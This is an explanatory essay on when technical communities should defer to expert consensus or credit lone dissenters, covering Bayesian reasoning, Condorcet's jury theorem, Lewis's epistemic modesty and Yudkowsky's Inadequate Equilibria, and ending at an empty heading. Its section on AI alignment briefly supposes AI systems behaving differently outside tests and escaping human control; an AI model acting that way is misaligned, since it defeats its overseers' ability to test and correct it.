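# When Technical Communities Should Defer to Consensus and When They Should Credit Lone Dissenters

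## What deferring to a consensus and crediting a dissenter mean

Scientists, engineers and other specialists often decide what to believe about a technical question by relying on the majority view among people who understand it. Occasionally, one or more competent people reject that view. They may have found an error that everyone else missed, or they may be wrong. Colleagues, managers, funders and regulators then have to decide how much weight the dissent deserves, often before anyone can check who is right.

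Philosophers treat the problem as part of social epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as the study of how people can best pursue the truth with the help of others or despite them. According to the encyclopedia's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group began to study disagreement rigorously only in the 21st century.

Deference means adopting another person's or group's view instead of the view one would form alone. Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022) distinguishes two reasons to defer. A patient who takes a doctor's word because the doctor knows better is deferring epistemically, and only this kind of deference bears on what is true. An employee who puts up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it is deferring to authority, and need not agree that the alarm belongs there. Large projects depend on deference to authority,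 since a hundred programmers will never all agree on the main design choices. But people who work for years on an operating assumption can slide into believing it, and outsiders can mistake their compliance for agreement.

Deference also comes in degrees. In Cotton-Barratt's example, someone is choosing between two jobs, and her friends and family overwhelmingly prefer the one that looks worse to her. Their opinion might change her choice if the decision is close, but not if she has a clear preference.

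### Belief, pursuit and precaution

Crediting a dissenter can mean raising one's probability that the dissenter is right, funding an investigation of the claim, or taking precautions in case the claim is true. People can do any one of these without the others, so those who argue over a dissenter can easily misunderstand each other.

Suppose that nineteen of the twenty engineers who look after a dam think its foundation is sound. The twentieth thinks that water is eroding it and that the dam will fail this spring if the reservoir is full. The manager has always put the chance of such a failure at 1 percent, and she finds nothing in his case that she had not already allowed for, so she keeps her estimate. But a failure would cost $400 million, so even a 1 percent chance means an expected loss of $4 million. She therefore pays $60,000 for drilling, because rock samples would settle the matter,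 and keeps the reservoir low until summer, which costs $500,000 in lost electricity. The warning led her to calculate the expected loss for the first time, but it did not change her opinion of the foundation. If the dispute had been about which of two long-dead engineers drew up the plans, she might have come to agree with the dissenter entirely and spent nothing.

Philosophers of science call spending effort on an idea "pursuit" and distinguish it from acceptance. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) adopts the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition, in which pursuing a hypothesis includes formulating it precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Achinstein explicitly excludes believing the hypothesis, or even thinking it probable. Many nineteenth-century chemists pursued John Dalton's atomic theory in this sense. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) reports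 that the chemist Edward Frankland could not "accept it as true" but kept using it "as a useful ladder".

Precaution differs from both belief and pursuit because nobody can abstain from it. A person can suspend judgement on a claim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that suspending judgement on whether to act is much the same as not acting. In its example, a doctor cannot tell whether surgery or continued medication is better for a patient, and her colleagues agree that it is a close call. She may reasonably have no opinion, but if she spends days thinking it over, the patient goes without surgery for those days.

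The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos while scientists had no proof that it caused lung disease, and that by the time the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In 1992 the governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Resnik takes a stronger and controversial position. He holds that a threat can be plausible enough to justify reasonable measures when there are scientific arguments for it, even if the people taking the measures think the harm is almost impossible. On his view, people can have good reason to guard against a harm without believing that it will occur.

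### Experts, peers and dissenters

All of this presupposes some way of telling who is competent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert in a domain as someone who holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. The expert must also know a substantial body of truths, because being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to meet this standard, whether or not they do.

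Outsiders mostly see an expert's reputation, which creates a dilemma that Worsnip describes in *Deference to Experts*. If "expert" means a person with the public status of one, experts are easy to find, but some of them will be misinformed, or biased by politics or by what wins grants. If it means a person with a reliable record, deferring to experts is sound advice, but laypeople can hardly follow it because checking the record takes much of the knowledge they lack. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. That seems a sensible default for an established science, but it helps less where the status itself is new.

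A consensus is a view held by a large majority of the people competent to judge a question. It can therefore survive one dissenter, but a sixty-forty split is too even to count as a consensus. A consensus also covers only the questions its members are competent to judge. Climate scientists can agree on how much the planet will warm, but, as Worsnip notes, they have no special expertise on what people today owe future generations.

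A lone dissenter is a competent person who rejects the consensus with few or no allies in the field. Members of a minority school also disagree with the majority, but they have allies. Physicists who favour the pilot-wave interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, have their own textbooks and students, and have spent decades answering objections. An onlooker knows that several competent people have examined such a school's arguments and still find them convincing, but may know of only one such person when the dissenter is alone.

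An outsider with no grasp of the field differs from a lone dissenter. Worsnip gives the example of laypeople who try to work out from raw climate data, without the training to make sense of it, whether human activity is warming the planet. He argues that even those who reach the right answer have made a mistake in procedure, because below some threshold of competence one's own judgement only adds noise. The distinction depends on a person's grasp of the field rather than their job title, so a chemist who has mastered climate models can be a lone dissenter about them, and a professor of climatology may be an outsider in economics.

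Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are, on balance, equally well placed to judge it and so equally likely to be right. One may have thought about the question for longer while the other has better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to the same mathematics problem. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40 percent of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20 percent. Danny therefore has no reason to favour his own answer the next time they disagree.

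A second example in the same article matters more for lone dissenters. Someone who is confident that the planet is warming may regard an acquaintance, Taylor, as just as likely as himself to judge the question correctly, while assuming that she will agree with him. But he also thinks that if she disagreed, there would be a 95 percent chance that he was the one who was right. He treats her as a peer only until she dissents, and a field can treat a respected member in the same way. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good the field's grounds for its original confidence were.

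### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

A person who defers still has a view of the evidence. Their impression is how likely a claim looks from the evidence alone, and their all-things-considered belief is how likely they think it is after taking into account what others think. The two can differ without contradiction. An engineer's impression might be that a design is 70 percent likely to be unsafe, while her all-things-considered belief is 20 percent because nine colleagues she respects have studied it and disagree.

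The vocabulary for this distinction began on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about errors of reasoning. A commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person holds before factoring in the opinions of others. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, took up the problem in a post on 12 April 2008. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) wrote that this kind of belief is arguably the more helpful one to know, whether or not a person sides with majorities. He asked readers for a name, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression", according to the entry *Independent impression* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The term saw little use until about 2017, when the researcher Katja Grace took up the distinction again. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis arrived at an equivalent distinction between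 credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered".

An example shows why Finney thought impressions were worth knowing. Ana, Ben and Carla judge separately how likely a valve is to fail, and their impressions are 70, 20 and 20 percent. The average is about 37 percent. Suppose they instead speak in turn and state only their all-things-considered beliefs. Ana says 70. Ben averages his impression with hers and says 45. Carla hears only Ben, averages her impression with his figure and says 32.5. An onlooker who averages the three announcements gets about 49 percent, because all three include Ana's impression. In a larger group, the same process can make one person's opinion look like a consensus. It can also hide dissent, if everyone who privately doubts the majority view defers to it before speaking.

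The line between a person's own impression and a belief taken from others is not perfectly sharp. According to the EA Forum entry, the economist Robin Hanson asked which of the two something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia would count as. A rough division is enough for most technical disputes, provided that people say which one they are reporting.

### Combining a base rate with the evidence

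Reaching an all-things-considered belief about a dissenter requires both the base rate, which is how often claims of this kind turn out to be true, and the evidence in the particular case. Bayes' rule combines the two.

The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a horse with odds of winning of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains. In this form the rule reads:

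posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E, P(H given E) is P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E), and P(not-H given E) is P(not-H) × P(E given not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

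Suppose that 1 in 50 serious dissents is right, so the prior odds are 1:49. A dissenter then correctly predicts the result of an experiment that the majority expected to go the other way. If such a success has a probability of 80 percent when a dissenter is right and 8 percent when the dissenter is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10:49. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts these odds to a probability of 10/59, or about 17 percent. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through the same conversion with a medical test. The dissenter is still probably wrong, although the claim is now more than eight times as probable as before.

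The same arithmetic applies to medical and drug tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example in which 3 percent of a population use heroin, and a test detects 95 percent of users but also wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 23 percent chance of being a user.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate. With the same likelihood ratio of 10, a base rate of 1 in 10 gives a probability of 53 percent, and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 percent. The 1 in 50 figure is invented for illustration, and a real one has to come from the record of past dissenters.

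It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. A base rate for serious dissents already accounts for a competent person disagreeing with most of the field, so neither the dissenter's competence nor the majority's view can also go into the likelihood ratio. A second successful prediction, independent of the first and equally strong as evidence, would raise the odds to 100:49, a probability of 67 percent. The agreement of a colleague who has only read the dissenter's memo would raise them far less.

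### Why AI alignment is a hard case

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data, reward the behaviour they want and test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A system that does well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Some researchers fear that systems much more capable than people could permanently escape human control, while others who know the technology just as well think this unlikely.

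Hardly anyone worked on alignment full time before the 2010s, and researchers in the field still disagree about what would count as progress. They have had little time to build a record that would show which of them are reliable, so an outsider who wants to defer has to rely on status.

The feared outcome, an AI system taking control away from humanity, also has no precedent, so nobody can count how often warnings of it come true. Any base rate has to come from other kinds of warning, and people can reasonably disagree about which kinds are similar enough. The likelihood ratio is no easier to estimate. If a dissenter expects disaster only once systems pass some level of ability, years without disaster before that point are almost as probable on the dissenter's view as on the majority's. Those years are therefore very weak evidence for either view, and the decisive evidence could be the disaster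 itself.

Finally, many of the experts work for the companies that build the systems. They know the technology most closely, but their salaries, and often their shares, depend on its success. Selection can push expert opinion the other way, because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom make a career of studying it. A reader who commented on Cotton-Barratt's essay suspected that experts on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, owe their position partly to the beliefs they already held.

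Cotton-Barratt illustrates deferring with the example of a person who thinks AI risk sounds mad, but notices that many clever people take it seriously and decides to look into it. That person has started to pursue the claim even though their own impression of it hasn't changed.

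## The case for deferring to the expert consensus

The obvious policy for people who cannot follow a technical dispute is to believe what most of the experts believe. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the more controversial claim that people who can follow the dispute, including the dissenter, should do the same. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases a person's probability for a claim should depend mainly on what equally or more reliable people think, and that the person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other epistemic peer.

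Lewis's first example is a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's shares will fall. Her family could argue with her about what Google is worth. They could also point out that she will be betting against hedge funds with better information, that most amateur day traders make little money, and that everyone else in the family thinks the plan is terrible. These last points are evidence about how often people in her position turn out to be right, rather than about Google, and Lewis thinks such evidence should nearly always decide the matter.

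Almost everyone accepts a weak version of this view. Someone who thinks the bins are collected on Thursday has a reason to doubt it if all the neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday. Lewis's version is much stronger, because it gives hardly any special weight to a person's own reading of the evidence.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have argued about one tree until each knows all of the other's reasons, and they still disagree. Adam thinks the probability that it is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice thinks it is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows both figures and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 0.6.

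Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 as well. They also know they are peers, so Adam should think he is as likely to be missing something as Beatrice is. They have the same information, and the right probability given that information cannot depend on which of them a person is.

Lewis adds that over a long series of trees Oliver's policy would produce less error than leaning towards either friend. A standard measure of accuracy, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, supports this. The outcome is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it is not. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it is not an oak, their errors are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver's is 0.36. On each tree, one of the two friends has a smaller error than Oliver, but nobody knows in advance which one.

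Lewis argues that Adam should not move part of the way back from 0.6 towards 0.8 just because he can still see the leaf shapes that convinced him, since this would count his reasons twice. His 0.8 already reflects everything he noticed about the tree, including the leaves, and it has gone into the 0.6. If he now averages 0.6 with 0.8, he gets 0.7, as he would by giving his own judgement three times the weight of Beatrice's.

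Lewis concedes in a footnote that simple averaging is not quite the right rule. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) shows that the most obvious ways to state the idea in probabilistic terms are untenable. One problem is that the result depends on the order of averaging. Someone with a credence of 0.8 who averages first with a peer at 0.4 and then with a peer at 0.2 ends at 0.4, but in the opposite order she ends at 0.45.

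Averaging also gives the wrong answer when peers have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds independent evidence that favours a claim by 4 to 1. Each will be 80 percent confident, so their average will also be 80 percent, but their combined evidence favours the claim by 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. Lewis expects a more precise rule to give much the same results as splitting the difference. That is plausible for Adam and Beatrice, who share all their evidence, but less plausible for people who have different evidence.

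### Why numbers favour the majority

The benefit of averaging grows with the number of peers. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than all or almost all of the individual guesses. If the guesses scatter independently around the true number, the typical error of the average is the typical error of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses therefore cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

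The French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, only one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right (as long as the number stays odd, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

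For n voters who are each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If five voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 68 percent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98 percent.

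The less reliable the voters are, the more of them it takes for the majority to be reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority is more than 80 percent likely to be right with 17 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, but reaching that level takes 71 voters at 55 percent and 1,771 at 51 percent. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

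Under the same assumptions, a lone dissenter is very unlikely to be right, even if no individual expert is particularly reliable. Suppose that each of the twenty engineers at the dam is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that they split nineteen to one on a question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The dissenter's vote cancels one of the nineteen, and the remaining eighteen make the odds in favour of the majority 1.5^18 to 1, or about 1,500 to 1.

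### From peers to experts

Many people who reject an expert consensus are less qualified than the experts to judge the question. Lewis compares their judgement to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial, so nobody averages the two. His rule of thumb is to find the group best qualified to answer the question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer.

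He then considers the reasons people give for exempting themselves. Some have a simple argument that seems to settle the matter. An introductory economics course can persuade a student that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, but 38 American economists polled on whether it would harm low-skilled employment were fairly evenly divided. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know something the student does not.

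Others object that experts are biased, and Lewis asks why the objectors would be any less so. An ideology that distorts professional economics can distort amateur economics too, and the amateur knows less. Even experts with bad incentives usually find it easier to defend a claim that is true. A drug company wants evidence in favour of its product whether or not the product works, but the evidence is easier to get if it does. Critics of modesty, including Yudkowsky, think outsiders can sometimes tell where a whole profession is likely to go wrong.

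A lone dissenter's most important excuse for not deferring is new evidence. Lewis accepts that somebody has to be the first to know something, but most people who think they have evidence that overturns a consensus are mistaken. The experts may already know about the evidence and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be irrelevant. He therefore advises dissenters to adopt the view they expect the experts would hold after seeing the evidence, and to allow for their own bias in its favor.

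Contrarians who expect their evidence to persuade experts can test that expectation by publishing. If the experts barely change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked. Lewis also describes a bet suggested by the philosopher Pablo Stafforini, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion shifts significantly towards the contrarian's; otherwise the contrarian pays. Both tests depend on experts reading the work carefully, and a dissenter with a bad reputation may struggle to find experts willing to do so.

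Lewis admits that modesty gives the wrong answer whenever a maverick is right, but he thinks mavericks are more often wrong. He compares even people with a reputation for being correct contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. When such a contrarian attacks a consensus, onlookers should become less confident in it without changing sides. Lewis's view of these contrarians' record is only an impression, and he gives no tally of their successes and failures.

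### Equal weight or right reasons

Philosophers call the academic counterpart of Lewis's position the equal-weight view. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends it with the example of two friends who judge a series of horse races and consider each other equally good at it. Suppose it was reasonable for each to be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagreed about which horse had won. After many disagreements, each could reasonably be almost certain of having the better record, and so of being the better judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that each should be only 50 percent confident whenever they disagree.

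The philosopher David Christensen reaches much the same conclusion about two friends who split a restaurant bill, one calculating $43 each and the other $45. Like the students Janice and Danny, the friends are equally good at arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they should compromise on how confident they are in each answer, rather than settle on $44.

Under Elga's rule, a person who learns that an adviser disagrees should assign the same probability to being right as they would have assigned, before working through the question, to being right in a disagreement of this sort. If the adviser is a friend known to think badly in hot weather and the day is hot, the person may favour their own answer. They may also do so if the friend comes up with $280 for a modest dinner, because an answer that looks so absurd is usually a mistake. By the same rule, a field may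 be justified in dismissing a respected member's claim as absurd, but only if claims its members found equally absurd have nearly always been wrong.

Elga argues that a person with 99 peers should not count their own careful thought for more than a hundredth of the total, though some readers will feel that it deserves more. He appeals to Condorcet's reasoning. If 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic independently agree on a different answer to a sum, that person should become extremely confident that the 99 are right.

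The rule applies to fewer real disputes than these examples suggest. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she never regarded Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. The equal-weight view therefore does not require her to move halfway towards Beth's position. Lewis relies on more general signs of reliability, such as intelligence, knowledge and judgement, so his version would make it harder for Ann to dismiss Beth's opinion. Many scientific disputes are similar, because people who disagree about a conclusion often also disagree about which methods to trust.

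Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, grants that the equal-weight view can seem almost trivially true of horse races, but he argues that it is false, mainly because it ignores how well people handled the original evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two peers who study evidence that supports a hypothesis only to degree 0.3. Both misread it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Kelly finds it implausible that splitting the difference makes 0.8 the reasonable thing for them to believe.

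Kelly denies that a peer who judges the evidence well must give equal weight to the opinion of a peer who judges it badly. In 2005 he argued that a person who read the evidence correctly need not change their view at all. By 2010 he accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, so even the better reasoner may have to move toward the other's view, though not necessarily halfway.

Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If one person holds 0.7 and another holds a slightly lower figure, and both recognise that either figure is reasonable, they have no obvious reason to converge. To rule out such cases, a defender of the equal weight view has to say that even the slightest departure from the one correct figure is irrational.

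Defenders of the equal-weight view reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. Suppose a logician makes a subtle error in a proof, and a capable colleague checks the proof and approves it. The logician seems reasonable in trusting the proof, even though it is invalid. Kelly's view also has a practical weakness because, as he acknowledges, people who reason badly can be just as confident as people who reason well. Dissenters who have read the evidence correctly may be entitled to stand firm, but those who have misread it will think they are too. Onlookers who cannot judge the evidence have no way to tell the two groups apart, so Kelly's view gives them little reason to abandon the majority.

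### Whether modesty defeats itself and stops progress

Few philosophers accept a modesty as strong as Lewis's, so anyone who does would apparently have to defer to the majority and give it up. Weatherson, among others, has raised this objection, and he points out that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position.

Lewis calls his replies incomplete. He suggests that his opponents may only be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that people who do so are more accurate. He also argues that many respectable theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, including theories of how to act when unsure what is morally right. Milder views about giving ground to peers have the same problem. Ignoring disagreement altogether avoids it but is much less plausible, since it would mean paying no attention to the neighbours' bins. Lewis therefore recommends being modest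 about everything except modesty, and admits that this is inelegant.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice. He keeps a version that recommends compromising on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Some philosophers find this exemption arbitrary.

Christensen has a better answer, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone might think about a question for ten minutes and then learn that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. Surely this person should change sides. But the principle behind that advice would also recommend its own rejection if enough experts came to reject it. The objection therefore counts equally against advice that almost everyone accepts, and it doesn't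 show that people who defer about medicine or engineering end up less accurate.

Another objection is that a field full of modest people would stop making progress, since nobody would look for mistakes in the consensus. Lewis agrees that this would happen if everyone only deferred. His solution is to keep impressions separate from all-things-considered beliefs. A researcher can build her own model, conclude from it that the field is wrong, and argue for that conclusion in public, while still thinking that she is probably mistaken. Her work can still be worthwhile, because if many people search this way, one of them may well find something better.

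Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who sees himself as a "worker ant" nudging his profession towards the truth. Sumner adds that a dictator who shared his opinions should still carry out the policy that most economists favour. Lewis suspects that many people could not spend a career on an idea they expected to fail, and that the best researchers may have to be overconfident. He regards their overconfidence as a drawback that the community should moderate, and suggests that these researchers look for new ideas while more cautious people judge those ideas.

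### What the argument needs

People have to know who the experts are before they can defer to them. Lewis uses an example from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which someone in the early 1940s wonders whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones are coming. Specialists in explosives would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said yes. The person would already have to know something about the subject to recognize that physicists were the right experts to ask.

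Lewis suggests looking for indirect signs, such as whether explosives specialists who talked to the physicists changed their minds, or what governments with access to both groups decided to do. These signs are good evidence when visible, but the Manhattan Project was secret, so hardly anyone outside it could have seen them.

The experts' agreement also has to cover the exact question asked. In another of Drexler's examples, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed about how much acceleration space travel would require. But the astronomers had no special knowledge of whether a rocket could produce it, so they were the wrong people to ask whether space travel was possible. Similarly, public health experts know a great deal about the effects of smoking but usually much less about those of nicotine.

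Lewis's remedy is for people to work out for themselves which considerations a question depends on, then defer to the experts on how much weight to give each one. This would have helped with the rockets. But the more of this work people have to do, the more they rely on the independent judgement that modesty was meant to replace, and Lewis concedes that the exercise starts to resemble such judgement.

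Finally, the arithmetic that favors large majorities assumes that voters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people who have never met tend to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, methods and concepts. If they also copy one another's opinions, the size of the majority is even weaker evidence that it is right.

Dietrich (2008) argues that no single interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions. Voters' errors may be independent among cases where the shared evidence is equally good or bad. But when that evidence is misleading, most voters are probably wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones, but that even an enormous group is not infallible.

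A lone dissenter can be far more likely to be right when the experts share a source of error than when their errors are independent. Suppose the twenty engineers at the dam all rely on the same survey of the site. Such surveys are sound three times out of four, and each engineer then has a 70 percent chance of being right. When the survey is misleading, that chance falls to 30 percent. Each engineer is still right 60 percent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). But a split of nineteen to one now favours the majority by only about 3 to 1, compared with 1,500 to 1 if their errors were independent. Adding another hundred engineers who agreed with the majority because of the same survey would barely change the 3 to 1 odds.

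## The case for backing one's own judgement against the experts

If experts can share a source of error, it would help to know which groups probably do. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that this depends on a field's incentives. He thinks some fields reward accuracy so well that an outsider should hardly ever disagree with them, while others reward it so badly that an informed outsider can sometimes know better. The book, published in the same autumn as Lewis's essay, attacks the kind of modesty that Lewis defends.

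Hardly any academics worked on AI alignment before 2015, and Yudkowsky asks early on whether he should have inferred from this that there was no useful work to do. Anyone who claims to see something important that a whole profession has missed faces the same question of why, if it is really there, nobody has picked it up.

### When a field should be hard to beat

Suppose someone thinks that Microsoft's shares are 5 percent too cheap. Thousands of highly paid analysts have the same public information, and any of them who noticed that the shares were underpriced could make a fortune by buying them. Their buying would raise the price until the shares were no longer underpriced. Yudkowsky concludes that the person has almost certainly made a mistake, even if they cannot find it. Economists call such a price efficient. It may rise or fall sharply when news arrives, but nobody can predict from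 public information which way it will move on average.

A market corrects a wrong price only if people who spot the error can profit by trading against it. This often fails with houses. If 20,000 overoptimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses in a boom town, they set the price, even if 10,000 investors correctly expect a slump. The investors could short a company's shares by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later for less, but they can't do this with a particular house. Bargains are still rare, because any investor can buy one. An ordinary person may therefore be right that the town's houses cost too much, but can do little with the knowledge except sell a house or decline to buy one. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable.

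Most fields have no prices, so he asks whether people have already taken the easy opportunities to produce something valuable, such as saved lives, and calls the field adequate if they have. Suppose that researchers will take on any project that earns enough citations, and funders will pay for any project that brings enough prestige. Nobody will do a project that would save many lives but earn few citations and little prestige, even if everyone involved is clever and hard-working. A researcher willing to forgo citations will not find a funder willing to forgo prestige, and vice versa. An outsider may well see what they are missing, but will struggle to get money or recognition for pointing it out.

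### Why errors persist

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In one, the decision-makers gain nothing from getting the decision right. In another, the necessary information exists, but they can't get it in a form they can trust. The honest seller of a good used car has this problem, because a dishonest seller would also say the car was good. Someone who has found a serious error in medical practice may be just as hard to distinguish from hundreds of others demanding attention.

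Finally, a system can be stuck in a bad equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone. Buyers and sellers each use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the other group is there. A better site would attract neither group unless both moved at once. Yudkowsky thinks science has similar traps. If a researcher adopts better statistical methods, the leading journals may reject the results, and universities hire people who publish in those journals.

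Yudkowsky's main example is the intravenous food that US hospitals gave to babies who could not digest milk. For decades its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. He quotes a popular diet book's account of a trial in babies who already had such damage. Three of the 42 babies switched to fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant, compared with twelve deaths and six transplants among the 49 who stayed on soybean oil. Yet Yudkowsky writes that as late as 2012 only one hospital in the country could provide the fish-oil formula, and that selling it across state lines was illegal. Researchers would have gained little fame from a large confirming trial, and few members of the public understood the biochemistry well enough to protest.

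Such a diagnosis makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence, but it does not show that their critic is right. Suppose a claim looks 10 percent likely before anyone consults the experts, and they reject it. If their rejection is 20 times more probable when the claim is false than when it is true, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:180, or about half a percent. If it then turns out that they would have rejected the claim whether or not it was true, their rejection is no evidence against it. The probability returns to 10 percent, and the critic still needs evidence to raise it further.

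People can also easily find dysfunction where there is none. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, a hypothetical cynic explains the babies' deaths by supposing that parents do not really care. In fact, some parents drove for hours every month to fetch the better formula from another state.

Yudkowsky made a mistake of this kind himself. Physicists had predicted a particle called the Higgs boson, and experiments had ruled out 90 percent of its possible masses without finding it. After reading attacks on another area of theoretical physics, he bet $25 at even odds that the particle would never be found. If every mass was equally likely at first, the failed searches had cut the odds that it existed by a factor of ten, so the bet made sense only for someone who had started with odds below 10 to 1 in its favour. Physicists found the particle in the remaining range,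 and he concluded that they deserved more trust.

### The Bank of Japan

For a report on self-improving AI, Yudkowsky needed to estimate how fast a fully developed country's economy grows. He left out Japan because he thought its central bank was holding the economy back by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this. Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as an ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation. Macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction. Yudkowsky had also been badly wrong in earlier unorthodox claims, for instance about the causes of obesity.

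Yudkowsky's answer began with incentives. The Bank of Japan's governors received no bonus when the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake could not correct it, because only the bank controls the money supply, and they could not profit from it, because Japanese share prices already reflected the bad policy. An error costing trillions of dollars could therefore last for years, and the bank's experts' support for a policy was only weak evidence that the policy was sound. Yudkowsky felt free to judge the dispute by the arguments, as far as he could follow them, and by who had predicted events well. He sided with a group of economists that included Scott Sumner.

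Less than a month after the conversation, the bank changed course under a new governor and strong political pressure, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3 percent after adjusting for inflation.

Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked the example, and it is weaker than it looks. A short spell of growth cannot show what caused it. One reader pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, against 2.0 percent in the United States, so the old policy may not have been such a disaster. Nobel laureates and Japanese governments had also criticised the bank, so Yudkowsky was choosing between two groups of experts. A modest person could have made the same choice by asking which group had the better record, without understanding monetary policy.

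*Living in an Inadequate World* presents choosing between disagreeing experts as the normal way for an outsider to know better than the authorities. Yudkowsky compares it to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. He thinks a capable person can pick a side in a dispute between experts fairly often, and about once a year might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them than the standard solution. But he thinks most people should expect to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, after years of effort each time, and that anyone who claims more than ten such successes is a crackpot.

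These figures are guesses, but they make the book less encouraging to lone dissenters than its reputation suggests. Someone who sides with Sumner against a central bank has competent allies, whereas a lone dissenter usually claims to have made one of the rare original contributions.

### More light

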